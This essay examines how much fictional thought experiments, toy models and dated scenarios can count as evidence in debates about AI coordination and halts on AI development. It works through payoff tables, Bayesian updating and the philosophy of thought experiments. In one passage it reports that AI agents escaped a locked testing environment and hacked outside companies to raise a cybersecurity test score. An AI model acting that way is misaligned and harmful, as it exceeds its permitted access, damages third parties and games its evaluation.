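# The evidential weight of fictional thought experiments in arguments about AI coordination

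## What kinds of invented cases appear in arguments about AI coordination, and what are they meant to show?

A thought experiment is an imagined case used to learn about a question outside it. Physicists and philosophers have long used such cases, which also appear often in arguments about whether AI companies, governments or AI systems can coordinate. Coordinating means acting together for a result that no party can secure alone, often despite a temptation to back out. Nobody has yet tried an international halt to the development of advanced AI, so people who argue about one use parables, games, imagined societies and stories of the future.

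Suppose a writer describes a world in which the United States and China agree to stop training their most powerful AI systems, inspectors count the computer chips, and the agreement holds for ten years. A reader can learn a good deal from this story about what a halt would require, such as who would count the chips, who would pay the inspectors, and what would happen when one side caught the other cheating, even if the events are wildly improbable. A reader who offers the story as proof that a halt could work has a problem, because the governments' compliance is a stipulation, a fact that is true in an invented case only because the writer says so.

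### The debate in late 2026

The question became practical in 2026. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI labs asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development in case that became necessary (Fortune, 2026). On 12 September, the four biggest labs all endorsed a slower pace within a nine-hour period, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

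Governments have moved less far, and in different directions. Stan (2026) reported in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* that Washington planned to press other G20 members not to set up new bodies to oversee AI. Later in September, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping opened a channel for talks on the risks and benefits of AI. By November, the plans for those talks included shared testing methods and a direct alert line for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The US Treasury Secretary said the two presidents also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Britain wants a "Manchester Compact" on human control, disclosure of risks, independent checks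 and beneficial use (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

None of these steps between governments limits how fast anyone may develop AI. More than 60 civil society organisations and experts have called for a much stronger measure, a global moratorium on the most advanced systems, according to the Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*. Such a moratorium has no precedent in AI, so people arguing about one may turn to invented cases.

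### Caution, speed and defection

Much of the argument about AI coordination starts from the prisoner's dilemma. In this case, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither defects than if both do. Defecting means breaking or avoiding a joint arrangement for one's own advantage. Axios applied the dilemma to AI labs in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), saying that a slowdown everyone joins could make AI safer, but a lab or country that slows down alone may lose to its rivals.

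The table shows the dilemma for two AI developers, A and B, who each choose caution or speed. A's payoff comes first in each cell. The numbers are invented, and for now only their order matters.

| | B chooses caution | B chooses speed |
|---|---|---|
| **A chooses caution** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A chooses speed** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B is cautious, A gets 3 from being cautious and 4 from racing. If B races, A gets 0 from being cautious and 1 from racing. A does better by racing in both cases. B faces the same numbers, so both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by being cautious.

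That reasoning is valid for players whose payoffs run in that order, but real developers may not be such players. A developer who races alone might well cause a disaster and suffer from it too. If each 4 is replaced with a 2 for that reason, caution becomes the best reply to caution (3 against 2), though speed is still the best reply to speed (1 against 0). Neither developer then has any reason to leave an arrangement that both are keeping, and the obstacle is doubt about whether the other will keep it. An agreement for the original table needs penalties that outweigh the gain from racing, while one for the altered table may need little more than a reliable way for each developer to see what the other is doing.

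The events of September 2026 do not settle which table is closer to the truth. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, announced a precautionary slowdown, and Sam Altman said that OpenAI was slowing down too, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Players in the original table would not slow down. But a company can announce a slowdown without carrying it out, and Amodei also warned that Chinese companies might pull ahead. Huamani and Chan noted in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) that the companies' proposals depend on mutual collaboration and, to an extent, on government regulation, as one would expect from people tempted by the payoff of 4.

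These cases all concern coordination among developers and states. Coordination among AI systems is a separate subject, and people often worry that it will succeed. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, according to Axios. The agents were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. Agents that can do this are more worrying if they can also work together. Copies of one model share their training and may reason in much the same way, whereas governments have electorates, rival ministries and long memories of each other's conduct. Because of these differences, a story in which copies of an AI cooperate smoothly is poor evidence about Washington and Beijing, and a story of failed diplomacy gives little reason to expect that the copies would also fail to cooperate.

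### Five kinds of invented case

Five kinds come up again and again:

- A short parable is a brief story whose characters stand for something else. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, begins with Treebeard, the sentient tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello to another tree, as a figure for political institutions faced with fast-moving AI.
- An intuition pump, in the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term, is an imagined case designed to draw out a particular intuitive judgement. For example: the head of a rival lab telephones and promises to stop training tonight if you do. Do you believe her?
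- A toy model is a system with very few parts, often mathematical, that leaves out nearly everything about the situation it stands for. The payoff table is one, and researchers have built larger models of AI races on similar lines.
- An idealized civilization is an invented society whose people or institutions are, by stipulation, much better than ours, such as dath ilan, the world that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky created in fiction.
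- A dated scenario is a detailed story of how events could unfold, with a calendar attached. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, subtitled *Plan A*, decisive action by the US and Chinese governments delays superintelligence (AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every task) from 2030 to 2040.

The borders between these kinds of case are loose. El Skaf and Stuart observe in *Scientific Models and Thought Experiments* that models can be quite general, while thought experiments seem always to concern a particular situation. By that test, the payoff table becomes a thought experiment only when someone gives A and B names and a history. The table's generality is useful because the same reasoning applies to any two parties with payoffs in that order, whether they are labs, fishing fleets or armies. A scenario with dates covers only one course of events, and each added detail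 is another stipulation.

*Thought Experiments* (1996), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, shows the usual procedure with an old example from the Roman poet Lucretius, who imagined throwing a spear at the edge of the universe. If the spear flies through, there is no edge there. If it bounces back, something beyond the supposed edge stopped it, and that thing must itself be in space. Lucretius concluded that space has no edge and must therefore be infinite. He imagined a situation, saw what would happen in it and drew a conclusion. The conclusion does not follow, because he assumed that anything without an edge is infinite. A circle is finite but has no edge, and the universe might have a three-dimensional version of that shape. The vivid image of the spear makes the assumption easy to miss.

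Changing a small detail in an intuition pump can reverse the reader's judgement. The philosopher Frank Jackson imagined Mary, who knows everything that physics and neuroscience can teach about colour but has only ever seen black, white and grey. When she first sees a red tomato, she seems to learn something new, which suggests that there is more to experience than the physical facts. In Dennett's version, Mary is shown a bright blue banana and learns nothing new. She immediately objects that someone is tricking her, because she knows that bananas are yellow and what seeing yellow would do to her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rates the two versions about equally persuasive, although readers resist Dennett's conclusion more.

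Changing the details of the telephone call from the rival lab can just as easily change how people respond to it. Most people would probably lean towards trust if the caller were an old colleague who had let you walk through her idle data centre, and towards distrust if she were a stranger whose company was selling its shares to the public next month. Neither version contains any information about how often such promises are kept.

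Some invented cases don't serve as evidence, and they don't need to. Amodei uses Treebeard to illustrate his worry about slow institutions, then supports it with the factual claim that within four years, AI models went from barely producing one sensible line of code to doing most of the programming at the leading AI companies. Without Treebeard, the argument would be duller but just as well supported. Scenarios can also be useful without being evidence. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* offers five, ranging from a new AI winter to an intelligence explosion, and even if none of them comes true, policymakers can use them to check whether a policy would hold up across a range of futures.

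### Five claims that a case may support

Trouble starts when a case that supports a weak claim turns up as support for a strong one. Five claims need separating, here in rough order of how much they ask a reader to accept:

1. The idea is coherent: one can describe it without contradiction.
2. It is possible: nothing known about nature or technology rules it out.
3. It is feasible for people like us: given people in given circumstances would have a fair chance of bringing it about if they tried.
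4. It is likely: it will probably happen.
5. We should aim for it.

In one invented case, a government signs a treaty that halts advanced AI and trains a superintelligence in secret anyway. A competent novelist can show that this is coherent by writing the novel. But the novel might put the data centre inside a mountain with no power supply and no way to shed its heat, and few readers would notice. So a coherent story doesn't establish that the project is possible. That requires working out how many chips and how much electricity it would need, and where the heat would go.

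Even if the engineering is sound and some arrangement of chips, power lines and silent employees would work, we would still know almost nothing about whether a particular government could keep its own employees silent, or buy the chips from a supplier who reports sales to the inspectors. Feasibility depends on the country and the treaty.

A secret project can be feasible but unlikely, because feasibility concerns only what would happen if a government tried. The chance that a secret project succeeds is the chance that a government attempts one multiplied by the chance that the attempt succeeds. If an attempt has a 10% chance of success and the government is almost certain to make one, the overall chance is close to 10%. If there is only a 5% chance of an attempt, the overall chance is 0.5%.

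A dispute about *AI 2040* concerns this step. The AI Futures Project put the chance that a covert project would stay hidden and progress fast enough to matter at less than 10% "in this particular scenario", and inferred that such a project would not be worth attempting. A reader objected on the group's blog that China would win whether or not the project succeeded, because the agreement itself slows America down. But the agreement would slow America even if China complied, so this benefit gives China a reason to sign and no extra reason to cheat. The inference from "under 10%" to "not worth attempting" still has a gap, because a government that expects only a mild penalty if caught may be tempted by a small chance at an enormous prize. The figure also depends on the inspections that the scenario stipulates, and would presumably be higher under a treaty with weaker ones.

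An invented case may be enough to refute the claim that rivals can never keep an agreement to halt AI development, provided the case really is possible, because a single possible exception refutes a "never". The philosopher Roy Sorensen, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, treats this as one of the two basic forms of thought experiment. But the same case doesn't refute weaker claims. Analysts told ABC News that substantial US–Chinese cooperation on AI was unlikely any time soon, and Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said that the two countries' belief in AI's competitive value makes aggressive joint action "very difficult". Both judgements could be true even if a halt is possible. An invented case can't answer Kreps's point about what the real presidents want, because its author decides what the fictional ones want.

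Claims about whether a scenario is desirable differ from claims about its coherence, possibility, feasibility or likelihood. Those concern what could or will happen, whereas whether we should aim for a scenario also depends on what we value and what else we could do. Even if secret projects were 90% likely, that would be no reason to start one. The AI Futures Project calls Plan A a recommendation, not a prediction, and describes it as "plausible enough to aim for" and the least bad plan it knows of. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), on the blog Astral Codex Ten, similarly presents it as a wish list. The objection that Plan A probably won't happen therefore doesn't contradict the recommendation. Defending the recommendation requires showing that the plan has some real chance of happening and is better than the alternatives, taking into account what happens if people try it and fail.

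The payoff table shows how much the case for slowing down can depend on what happens if cooperation fails. Suppose the original numbers are now amounts, and A slows down in the hope that B will follow, which B does with probability *p*. A gets 3 if B follows and 0 otherwise, an average of 3*p*, compared with 1 for joining the race. Slowing down has the higher average when *p* is above one third, so it is worth trying at *p* = 0.4, even though B probably won't follow, but not at *p* = 0.2. Now suppose that monitoring lets A spot B's defection early and speed up again, so that A gets 0.9 instead of 0 when B defects. The average becomes 3*p* + 0.9(1 − *p*), which is more than 1 when *p* is above about 0.05. The numbers are made up, but the threshold drops from one in three to about one in twenty entirely because of what happens when the agreement breaks down, which a story in which everyone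 keeps the bargain leaves out.

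## Can an invented case be evidence at all?

Something is evidence for a claim if people are more likely to come across it when the claim is true than when it is false. A leaked memo about a secret treaty is evidence of the treaty because such memos turn up more often when a treaty exists. A novel about a secret treaty seems to fail this test, since a novelist can write one whether or not the treaty exists. Yet people learn from cases they have made up, and the dispute is over what they learn and where it comes from.

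### The case against fictional evidence

Yudkowsky (2007), in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, complained that more than half the time, people who heard about advanced AI brought up *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots. He argued that this was a mistake even though none of them thought the films were true.

One problem is that storytellers can't express uncertainty. A forecaster can give 60% to one outcome, 30% to another, and the rest to things nobody has thought of, but a novelist has to choose one outcome. Yudkowsky wrote a spoof in which the hero carries a titanium sword with 30% probability, an iron crowbar with 20% and a black discus with 45%, and the result is unreadable. Someone who thinks an AI treaty has a one in five chance of lasting ten years must write a story in which it either lasts or collapses, and readers can't recover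 that estimate from the finished story.

Storytellers also choose outcomes for reasons unrelated to their likelihood. Yudkowsky quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who observed that films don't show humankind suddenly going extinct without warning. That may be much more probable than heroes beating back an army of robots, but it wouldn't be much fun to watch. Stories about treaties probably lean towards betrayal for the same reason, since an agreement that inspectors verify every quarter for thirty years would make a dull book.

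A story also describes only one of many possible outcomes. Suppose a story about a treaty settles twenty yes-or-no questions, such as whether China signs, whether the US Senate ratifies and whether inspectors may enter military sites. There are 2²⁰ ways to answer them, about a million, and the story gives one. Yudkowsky measures evidence in bits, each of which halves the number of possibilities. Picking out a single future from more than 10³⁰ might take 100 bits. Someone who opens the discussion by asking whether AI will put us in capsules, as in *The Matrix*, is already treating that future as one of a few serious candidates. An honest inquiry would need 98 bits of evidence to narrow the possibilities to about four, and the film provides none of it.

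Yudkowsky also noticed that people treat stories as historical cases. They say "But didn't that lead to nuclear war in *The Terminator*?" as they might cite the fall of an Italian city-state. Yudkowsky admits to doing it too. Someone discussing whether linking brains to computers would make people much more intelligent cited a Vernor Vinge novel in which the most technologically advanced character, Tunç Blumenthal, didn't seem very powerful. Yudkowsky replied indignantly that Tunç had lost most of his hardware, and only then realised that neither Tunç nor the hardware existed. Only Vinge's decision to write the character that way was real, and Yudkowsky allows that this decision should get "an appropriate weight of evidence".

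Yudkowsky's argument still lets some stories count as weak evidence, because an expert's choices in writing a story carry some information about what the expert believes. If a retired arms inspector writes a novel in which her inspectors miss a hidden data centre because their hosts decide which roads are open, readers learn a little about what worries inspectors. But they would learn more by asking her, since she could tell them which details she believes and which she added for the plot.

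### Insight without evidence

The computer engineer Wei Dai replied in 2010 that fiction can provide insight even if it can't provide much evidence. Dai described a main form of insight as a hypothesis that a person had never thought of but should have given a probability well above zero.

To separate insight from evidence, Dai imagines a reasoner with unlimited computation that starts with sensible probabilities and instantly sees everything that follows from them. This reasoner still needs evidence, because thinking alone can't reveal whether there is a data centre in a particular valley. But a story can't help it, because it has already considered every story and given each the right weight. Stories can help people because we can keep only a few possibilities in mind and follow an argument for only so many steps.

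Alex Flint's *When does an insight count as evidence?* raised the underlying puzzle with two examples. One is P versus NP, the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. The axioms of set theory may already determine the answer, but nobody could derive it when Flint wrote. A sensible person would ask mathematicians, settle on a probability, and change it if a proof appeared, even though a proof adds no new observation of the world. The other example is a medical test with a 1% false-positive rate for an illness that affects one person in a million. Flint's imaginary friend hears that a patient has tested positive and guesses that the patient is probably ill. But among a million people, about 10,000 healthy ones will test positive and at most one sick one, so the chance of illness is about 1 in 10,000. The friend had all the numbers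 from the start but didn't know how to combine them. One reader suggested that an insight improves a person's best method for assigning probabilities but isn't itself evidence.

Something similar could happen to an official drafting an AI treaty. She has listed three ways to cheat: hidden data centres, smuggled chips and false reports. Then she reads a story in which a government trains a forbidden model in the open, in small pieces, under an exemption for medical research. She has learned nothing new about any government, but if her estimate of the risk covered only the three routes on her list, it was probably too low, and the story has given her a reason to raise it. How far to raise it depends on whether a model trained in pieces would work and whether inspectors would notice, which she would need to ask an engineer.

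Readers may also learn something about themselves from fiction. According to *Learning from counterfactuals* (2020), a reader's emotional reaction to invented events is real, and can reveal what the reader cares about or is prepared to believe. A commenter pointed out how this could go wrong. Suppose a novelist mistakenly believes that X causes Y, and writes a novel in which the hero does X, Y follows and everyone is happy. Readers who love Y may come away in favour of X. If X is a secret pact and Y is a safe world, a moving novel could win support for secret pacts without anyone having checked that they make the world safer.

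### How far a story should move a belief

We can use the likelihood ratio from probability theory to work out how much a story should change someone's mind. It is the probability of a piece of evidence if a claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio of 1 leaves belief unchanged, and the further the ratio is from 1, the more belief should move.

Let H be the claim that secret coordination on AI among major powers is feasible. Suppose that someone starts out 10% confident in H. (This number and all those below are illustrative. Nobody has measured them.) She then learns that a novelist has written a coherent story in which such a plan succeeds. Novelists are resourceful, so suppose that the chance of such a story existing is 0.95 if H is true and 0.90 if it is false. Her new confidence should be

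(0.10 × 0.95) / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.90) = 0.095 / 0.905 ≈ 10.5%.

The story has barely moved her. Now suppose that she learns instead that the story has survived hostile critics, among them a former intelligence officer, an engineer who designs data centres and a historian of arms control, who all tried to find something in it that couldn't happen. If the chance of surviving them is 0.60 when H is true and 0.15 when it is false, the result is

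(0.10 × 0.60) / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.15) = 0.060 / 0.195 ≈ 31%.

Her confidence has tripled, although 31% still means that H is probably false. The table adds three variations, each starting from 10%.

| What she learns | Probability if H is true | Probability if H is false | Likelihood ratio | New confidence in H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A coherent story exists | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.06 | 10.5% |
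| The story survives hostile critics | 0.60 | 0.15 | 4 | 31% |
| The story fails with hostile critics | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.47 | 5% |
| The story survives friendly critics | 0.90 | 0.85 | 1.06 | 10.5% |
| At least one of ten versions survives hostile critics | over 0.99 | 0.80 | 1.2 | 12% |

A story's coherence is little evidence about governments, since a good novelist can write a coherent story whether or not H is true. The critics make the story more informative by testing it against their knowledge of the real world. If the engineer knows that a data centre of the size described would show up in the regional power supply, the story fails however well it is written. This also makes the test risky for the author, because failing it should cut the reader's confidence to about 5%. Passing it adds almost no evidence if the critics are friendly and approve nearly every story.

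The last row covers a writer who keeps revising. It assumes that each version has the same chance of surviving as before, independently of the others, and that readers learn only that one of the ten survived. Even if H is false, the chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 80%, so the survivor is weak evidence. Real revisions would complicate the calculation, because a writer who fixes a technical error may improve the plan as well as the story. But readers still need to know how many versions failed, and whether each revision solved the critics' problem or only moved it out of view.

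Adding more stories doesn't help much either. Twenty coherent stories would raise confidence from 10% to about 25% if each were independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.06. In practice, writers read one another and share conventions, so once one coherent story exists, the next nineteen are to be expected and add little evidence.

### Where the knowledge comes from

The critics in this example bring real knowledge into the story from outside. In *Why Thought Experiments do not Transcend Empiricism* (2004), the philosopher of science John Norton holds that all knowledge of the world in a thought experiment comes from outside it, because pure thought can only transform what people already know. He treats a thought experiment as an ordinary argument in the form of a picture or a story. Like any argument, it can fail through a false premise or a bad inference. Some premises may be unstated.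 When Lucretius imagined throwing a spear at the edge of space, he relied on the everyday experience that there is always something beyond a barrier.

Norton's view has the advantage of explaining how two thought experiments can reach opposite conclusions. Aristotle had one that contradicted the spear thought experiment. He imagined an infinitely long line turning about a point until it crossed a second infinite line that was parallel to it at the start. Once the turning line has moved even slightly, the two already cross somewhere far away, so there is no first position at which they meet. Aristotle thought this absurd and concluded that the universe must be finite.

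One of Norton's pairs concerns a helicopter rotor. A rotor's lift is the mass of air it pushes down each second, multiplied by the speed of that air. Doubling the rotor's radius quadruples the area it sweeps. If its speed of rotation is also halved, the air moves half as fast, so the rotor pushes down twice the mass of air each second at half the speed, and the lift stays the same. Repeating this for ever seems to give an infinitely large rotor that produces lift without turning. But a rotor that never turns produces no lift at any size, and doubling its radius for ever gives an infinitely large, motionless rotor with no lift. Both arguments assume that whatever holds at every finite size also holds at infinity, and that assumption must be false in at least one of them.

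Thought experiments "can and often do yield false results", as Norton writes elsewhere. A well-known puzzle from special relativity, in which objects are shorter along their direction of motion, shows how this can happen. A rod and a slot in a metal plate have the same length when at rest. The rod flies lengthwise along the plate at enormous speed while drifting sideways towards the slot. To someone standing on the plate, the moving rod is shorter than the slot, so it passes through. To someone riding on the rod, the slot is moving and therefore shorter than the rod, so the rod seems bound to hit the plate. The rider's mistake is to assume that both ends of the rod reach the slot at the same moment. They do for the person on the plate, but events that are simultaneous for one observer need not be so for another. For the rider, the plate is tilted and the front end of the rod goes through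 first, which lets the longer rod pass through the shorter slot. Both descriptions look right, and the mistake shows up only when someone writes out the assumption about timing.

Norton uses the existence of such pairs as a test: any theory of thought experiments has to explain what went wrong inside the one that failed, not just cite outside evidence that its conclusion is false. Supporters of almost every scientific theory, true or false, have found thought experiments in its favour, so thought experiments as a group have no record of success that would justify trusting them. If some are reliable, something within them must distinguish them from the rest. Norton argues that this can only be a form of reasoning that also works with other contents, which makes it an argument in a broad sense.

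Other philosophers think that thought experiments can do more. James Robert Brown holds that the laws of nature exist in an abstract, Platonic realm, and that the right sort of thought experiment lets people grasp them directly. Norton doubts that there is such a realm, but his stronger objection applies even if it exists. People know a lot about when their eyesight fails, such as in dim light or at a distance, but they have no comparable knowledge of when their grasp of this realm fails. If two people perceive opposite laws in two thought experiments, Brown's theory offers no way to tell which of them is wrong. Brown applies his idea only to laws of nature and mathematics, but the same problem arises for anyone who reads a story about a broken treaty and says they can just see that rivals will never trust each other.

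Tamar Gendler's account is less exotic. Like Thomas Kuhn, she thinks a thought experiment can change the concepts people think with in a way that argument alone can't. Her main example is Galileo's thought experiment against the Aristotelian view that heavier bodies fall faster. On that view, if someone ties a light stone to a heavy one, the light stone should slow the heavy one, so the pair should fall more slowly than the heavy stone alone. But the pair weighs more, so it should also fall faster. Accepting that all bodies fall at the same speed removes the contradiction.

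Norton replies that arguments reshape concepts too. Mathematicians once assumed that every property defines a set. Bertrand Russell asked about the set of all sets that aren't members of themselves, which is a member of itself if and only if it isn't. This short argument forced mathematicians to change their concept of a set. Norton also observes that a contradiction shows only that some belief has to go, not which one. The way someone tells a story may influence which belief the reader gives up, but Norton sees no reason to expect it to steer them towards the truth.

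Gendler's account fits some stories about coordination. In one such story, two governments sign an agreement to halt AI development, and both sincerely mean to keep it. Neither can show the other what is happening in its data centres, each hears rumours, and within a year both have started training again. A reader who used to ask only whether a rival could be trusted may now separate the wish to comply from the ability to prove compliance. That distinction is useful, and an insight in Dai's sense, but the story doesn't show whether Washington and Beijing lack the wish or the ability.

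On a third view, people learn from a thought experiment by building a working model of the situation in their heads and running it. Someone who wonders whether a sofa will fit round the bend in a staircase usually imagines turning it rather than listing premises. Cooper (2005), in *Thought Experiments*, defends a related idea. A thought experimenter adjusts her picture of the world as she answers a series of "what if" questions, and concludes that the scenario is possible if she reaches a consistent model, or impossible if there is none. Norton doesn't see mental models as a threat to his own theory. He argues that if running them is reliable, it must follow rules, and those rules would be a logic, perhaps an exotic one, which would make "a nice extension" of his theory.

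For arguments about AI, who is right about this matters less than where a mental model gets its content. Most people have spent their lives moving solid objects, so the sofas they imagine behave much like real ones. Very few have negotiated with the Chinese government or run an inspectorate, and a reader's mental model of the Politburo may come largely from newspapers and films. The reader will still reach an answer when imagining how Beijing would respond to a proposed halt, and it may feel as natural as the one about the sofa.

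Michael Stuart objects to Norton's theory in *Norton and the Logic of Thought Experiments* (2016), arguing that by Norton's own empiricist standards, logical form never gives a thought experiment any deep justification. In *The material theory of induction and the epistemology of thought experiments* (2020), he compares the theory with another of Norton's views, that facts about the subject matter ultimately justify an inductive argument. If a few samples of a pure metal melt at the same temperature, it's safe to conclude that other samples will too. The same reasoning about wax is unsafe, because "wax" covers many different mixtures. The two arguments have the same form and differ in strength only because of the chemistry.

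Someone might argue that Washington and Beijing could keep a treaty limiting their AI training runs because Washington and Moscow kept one limiting their missiles. The strength of this argument depends on whether training runs resemble missiles in the respects that made the missile treaty work, such as how easily the other side can count them. Nobody can judge it by its form or by how well a story dramatises it.

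### Two stories about a secret halt

Norton's method works on coordination as well as on rotors. Here are two stories with the same beginning.

*In 2028, the United States and China secretly agree to cap the size of their AI training runs. Each sends sixty engineers to read the electricity meters in the other's data centres. The engineers think that they are checking compliance with a climate agreement. Only forty officials know the truth. The cap holds for ten years, and not a word of it reaches the press.*

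*In 2028, the United States and China secretly agree to cap the size of their AI training runs. Each sends sixty engineers to read the electricity meters in the other's data centres. The engineers think that they are checking compliance with a climate agreement. In the second month, one of them reports a huge rise in consumption at a site near Guiyang, and nobody can tell from the meters whether it's a forbidden training run or a busy week for a chatbot. To find out, the engineers would need to see how the chips are exchanging data, which no climate inspector has any reason to ask for. Both governments have to tell their engineers the truth, then the companies that run the sites, then the technicians who give them access. By the end of the year, 3,000 people know about the cap, and one of them has talked to a reporter.*

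Either story could persuade a reader who hadn't seen the other. Written out as arguments, both have as premises that the two governments want the cap, and that forty people can keep the secret but 3,000 can't. They differ only on whether inspectors can verify the cap without finding out what they are verifying. The first story relies on the unstated premise that they can, while the leak in the second happens because they can't.

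A reader who finds this premise has learned something useful from the pair, because she can now ask people who run data centres how much a computer's electricity use reveals about its work. Their answer could favour either story. She has also found two premises, left unquestioned in both stories, about how many people can keep a secret, and those need checking against real secrets. But she has no more reason than before to think that a secret halt would work or fail. The incident near Guiyang feels like a discovery about electricity meters, but it was invented for the second story's plot.

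### The dispute over *On Fleshling Safety*

In 2025, Yudkowsky himself faced the charge of relying on fictional evidence in *On Fleshling Safety*, a parable of about 23,000 words. He prefaced it by saying that it was best considered as nonfiction with a frame of fictional dialogue. The parable is about controlling AI rather than coordination, but parables about treaties can raise the same problem.

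Its main characters are Klurl and Trapaucius, two intelligent machines. Trapaucius seeded a planet with simple self-replicating chemicals long ago, and on a visit 20,000 years before the story begins, he found "fleshlings" there making hand axes and bows. He is sure that such feeble creatures can't have built nuclear weapons since then, and that they will accept their creator's corrections to their goals. Klurl thinks Trapaucius has no right to be sure of either. The planet is Earth, so readers know all along that Klurl is right to worry about the weapons. Trapaucius's confidence parallels that of people who expect AI systems to stay harmless or obedient.

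A critic on the forum LessWrong objected that Klurl is right by coincidence. Klurl raises very specific possibilities with little to support them, and they come true because the author set the story on Earth. In the critic's parody, two characters discuss which number a random device will display next, and one of them worries that it will be 8,888,888,888. The other gives a string of silly reasons why it won't be. The device then displays 8,888,888,888, and the worrier takes the credit. Rebutting the silly reasons did not make that number more likely, but the ending makes it look as though it did.

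A defender replied that Klurl's examples are the opposite of fictional evidence because they come from what really happened on Earth. Invented examples would have been worse, the defender argued, since readers could doubt whether such things were possible. The critic answered that prayer and lottery wins are both real, but a story in which someone prays and then wins the lottery is still fictional evidence for the power of prayer. The defender responded with a story in which someone fails to build a table, takes a woodworking class and then succeeds. That story seems fair because woodworking classes usually help, whereas most people who pray to win the lottery don't win. A reader must therefore already have some idea of how often such things happen to judge whether a story is fair.

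They also disagreed about what Klurl is claiming. The defender read him as mostly saying that Trapaucius shouldn't rule things out. The critic pointed out that Klurl also acts on his fears, by insisting that they fly to Earth at once. Klurl explains that nobody lives as long as he has by taking occasional small risks, which is a reason to hurry even if the danger is unlikely.

The defender is right about the narrower claim. Trapaucius says that creatures with hand axes and bows couldn't have nuclear weapons 20,000 years later, and human history refutes him. The argument doesn't need Klurl and Trapaucius, because the history is real. But the history of one planet is weak evidence about how often such creatures become dangerous. Another reader remarked that if someone seeded many Earths, very few of them might ever produce a technological civilisation. Yudkowsky could have set his parable on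 this Earth whether such creatures become dangerous one time in fifty or forty-nine times in fifty, so the ending isn't evidence for either figure. The critic therefore has the better case about frequency. A reader who finishes the story convinced that Klurl's fears were probable, and not merely possible, has treated Yudkowsky's choice of planet as evidence.

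## When does a result in an invented world carry over to the real one?

Writing a story out as an argument, as Norton recommends, shows what the story assumes, but not whether its conclusion also holds outside the story. Economists often face this problem because they reason about real markets by working out what happens in tiny imaginary ones. In *Credible Worlds*, Robert Sugden (2000) asked how anyone could learn about the world this way. He had spent much of his life building such models, and admitted some doubt about whether he was only playing a game.

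### A city made of coins

One of Sugden's two main examples comes from Thomas Schelling, who wondered why black and white Americans lived in such sharply separated neighbourhoods. Schelling thought it unlikely that almost all of them wanted to. In a book published in 1978, he invited readers to try an experiment with a sheet of paper, a roll of pennies and a roll of dimes:

1. Draw a grid of eight squares by eight.
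2. Scatter the coins over it, one to a square, and leave some squares empty. Pennies and dimes stand for two groups of people.
3. Choose a rule for when a coin is content. For example, at least a third of the coins on the squares around it must be of its own kind.
4. Move a discontented coin to the nearest empty square where it would be content.
5. Carry on until every coin is content.

A coin that follows this rule stays put even when it is outnumbered two to one. The pennies and dimes still tend to end up in separate blocks, because each move can set off others. Suppose a dime has eight neighbours, three of them dimes. Three out of eight is more than a third, so it stays. Then one of those three dimes moves away. Now only two of the first dime's seven neighbours are dimes, or 29%, so it moves too, and its departure may cause another dime to move. Sugden repeated the exercise on a computer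 and got the same result as Schelling.

Schelling showed that if people lived on a checkerboard, came in exactly two colours, were otherwise identical and moved by this rule, their cities would become segregated. As Sugden put it, "That is not an empirical claim at all: it is a theorem", and it would still be true if every real city were perfectly mixed.

Even if it is never applied to a real city, the theorem refutes the claim that sharp segregation must come from deliberate policy or from a strong wish to live apart. A contribution to the *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium* points out that such a counterexample may matter little if it works only when people act completely unlike real ones. But Sugden thinks that Schelling wanted to offer more than a counterexample. Schelling also described baseball players who don't mind a mixed cafeteria table but would feel awkward as the seventh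 at a table with six players of the other colour. He would have had little reason to include the players unless he believed that mild preferences like theirs help to divide real cities.

### Three inferences from model to world

Sugden sets out three ways to reason from the model to the real world. He writes F for the causal factors and R for the regularity they produce. In Schelling's model, F is a mild preference for not being heavily outnumbered, and R is sharp segregation. Each inference starts from the premise that F causes R in the model and adds an observation about the real world.

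| Inference | Observed in the real world | Conclusion about the real world |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | F operates and R occurs | F causes R |
| Prediction | F operates | R occurs |
| Abduction | R occurs | F operates |

The premises can all be true and the conclusion false. The explanation would fail if a city were segregated because of its laws and its residents' mild preferences made no difference. Abduction, which reasons from an effect back to its cause, would fail in a city whose residents have a strong desire to live apart rather than mild preferences.

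Sugden's other example, George Akerlof's model of the used-car market, shows how a prediction can go wrong. In it, sellers know how good their cars are, but buyers know only the average quality of the cars on sale. Suppose that cars are worth between $0 and $10,000 to their owners, with every value equally common, and 50% more to buyers. At a price of $6,000, only owners who value their cars at less than that will sell. The average car on offer is therefore worth $3,000 to its owner and $4,500 to a buyer, so nobody will pay $6,000 for it. Lowering the price doesn't help, because the better cars leave the market and the average remaining car is still worth 25% less to buyers than the price. No cars are sold, although every car would be worth more to a buyer than to its owner. If sellers knew as little as buyers, all the cars could be sold at any price between $5,000 and $7,500.

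Sellers of real used cars often do know more than buyers, yet people buy used cars every day. Akerlof's explanation, which may well be right, was that guarantees, brand names and similar institutions can make up for what buyers don't know. But the model includes none of these institutions, so someone who had only the model would have predicted that no used cars would be sold.

To apply the model's result to the real world, a person has to believe that F tends to cause R in general, but the model is only one case, and an imaginary one. Sugden calls this step from particular cases to a general claim an inductive leap. Further deduction inside the model cannot replace it.

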